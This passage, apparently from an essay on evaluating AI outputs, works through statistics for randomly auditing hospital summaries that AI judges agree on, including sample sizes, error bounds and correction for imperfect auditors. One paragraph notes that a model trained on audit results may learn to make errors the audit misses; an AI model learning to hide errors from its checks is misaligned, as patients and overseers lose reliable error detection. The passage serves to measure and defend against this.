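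To estimate how many agreed errors occur in practice, the hospital has to examine some summaries that the panel accepted unanimously. It should choose them at random and break them down as if they were in dispute. The number needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. To estimate a rate of 5% to within 2 percentage points, the hospital needs 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456 summaries. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many.

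This is practical for a large collection. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, breaking down 456 agreed items takes 8,208 judgments and raises the total from 57,000 to about 65,000. A hospital with 100 summaries a week might audit eight of the 80 on which its judges agree. This adds 144 judgments a week to its usual 660, but the hospital would need 57 weeks to audit 456 summaries. By then it may have changed its judges or the model that writes the summaries, and the older results may no longer apply.

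A smaller audit can still set an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. If the hospital audits 300 agreed summaries and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

Both calculations assume that the audit recognises every error. If it recognises only 40% of them, a true rate of 5% will look like 2%, and a clean sample of 300 sets the limit at 2.5% instead of 1%. False alarms distort the estimate in the other direction. If the audit recognises a share s of errors and wrongly flags a share f of sound summaries, the corrected rate is

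(share flagged − f) / (s − f)

For example, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.03, a true rate of 5% produces flags on 6.9% of summaries, and the formula converts this back to 5%. Planted errors can provide an estimate of s, but only for the kinds of error planted.

The quality of the audit therefore depends on the people or models that carry it out. Asking the original judges smaller questions won't help if none of them knows about the faulty monitor. The hospital should give at least part of the sample to someone with different expertise and the full trial reports. It could also have its AI judges list relevant facts first, as Song and colleagues did.

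Some errors would escape any available auditor. Im's two annotators initially agreed in only 65% of conversations on whether the agent had followed the written policy, and in 74% after they clarified the criterion. But they could at least tell that the question was difficult. Bowkis and colleagues describe a worse case from the history of physics, when scientists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. Physicists auditing a random sample of papers at that time would have approved those that relied on the aether, however large the sample.

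Random audits can also, in theory, reduce the training pressure towards hidden errors. If the developer audits 5% of agreed outputs and recognises every error in them, a hidden error has a one in 20 chance of being penalised. The penalty would then have to be 20 times as large to discourage hidden errors as much as if every one were caught. But a model trained on the audit results may learn to make errors that the audit also misses, so the developer should keep some audits out of training and use them only for measurement.

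The hospital should also review high-stakes summaries when its judges agree. If a fifth of the summaries they agree on could affect treatment, and errors are equally common in the rest, this review can find at most a fifth of the errors the judges all miss, but those are the ones most likely to hurt a patient. It can't replace the random audit, because the error rate among high-stakes summaries may differ from the rate among the rest.
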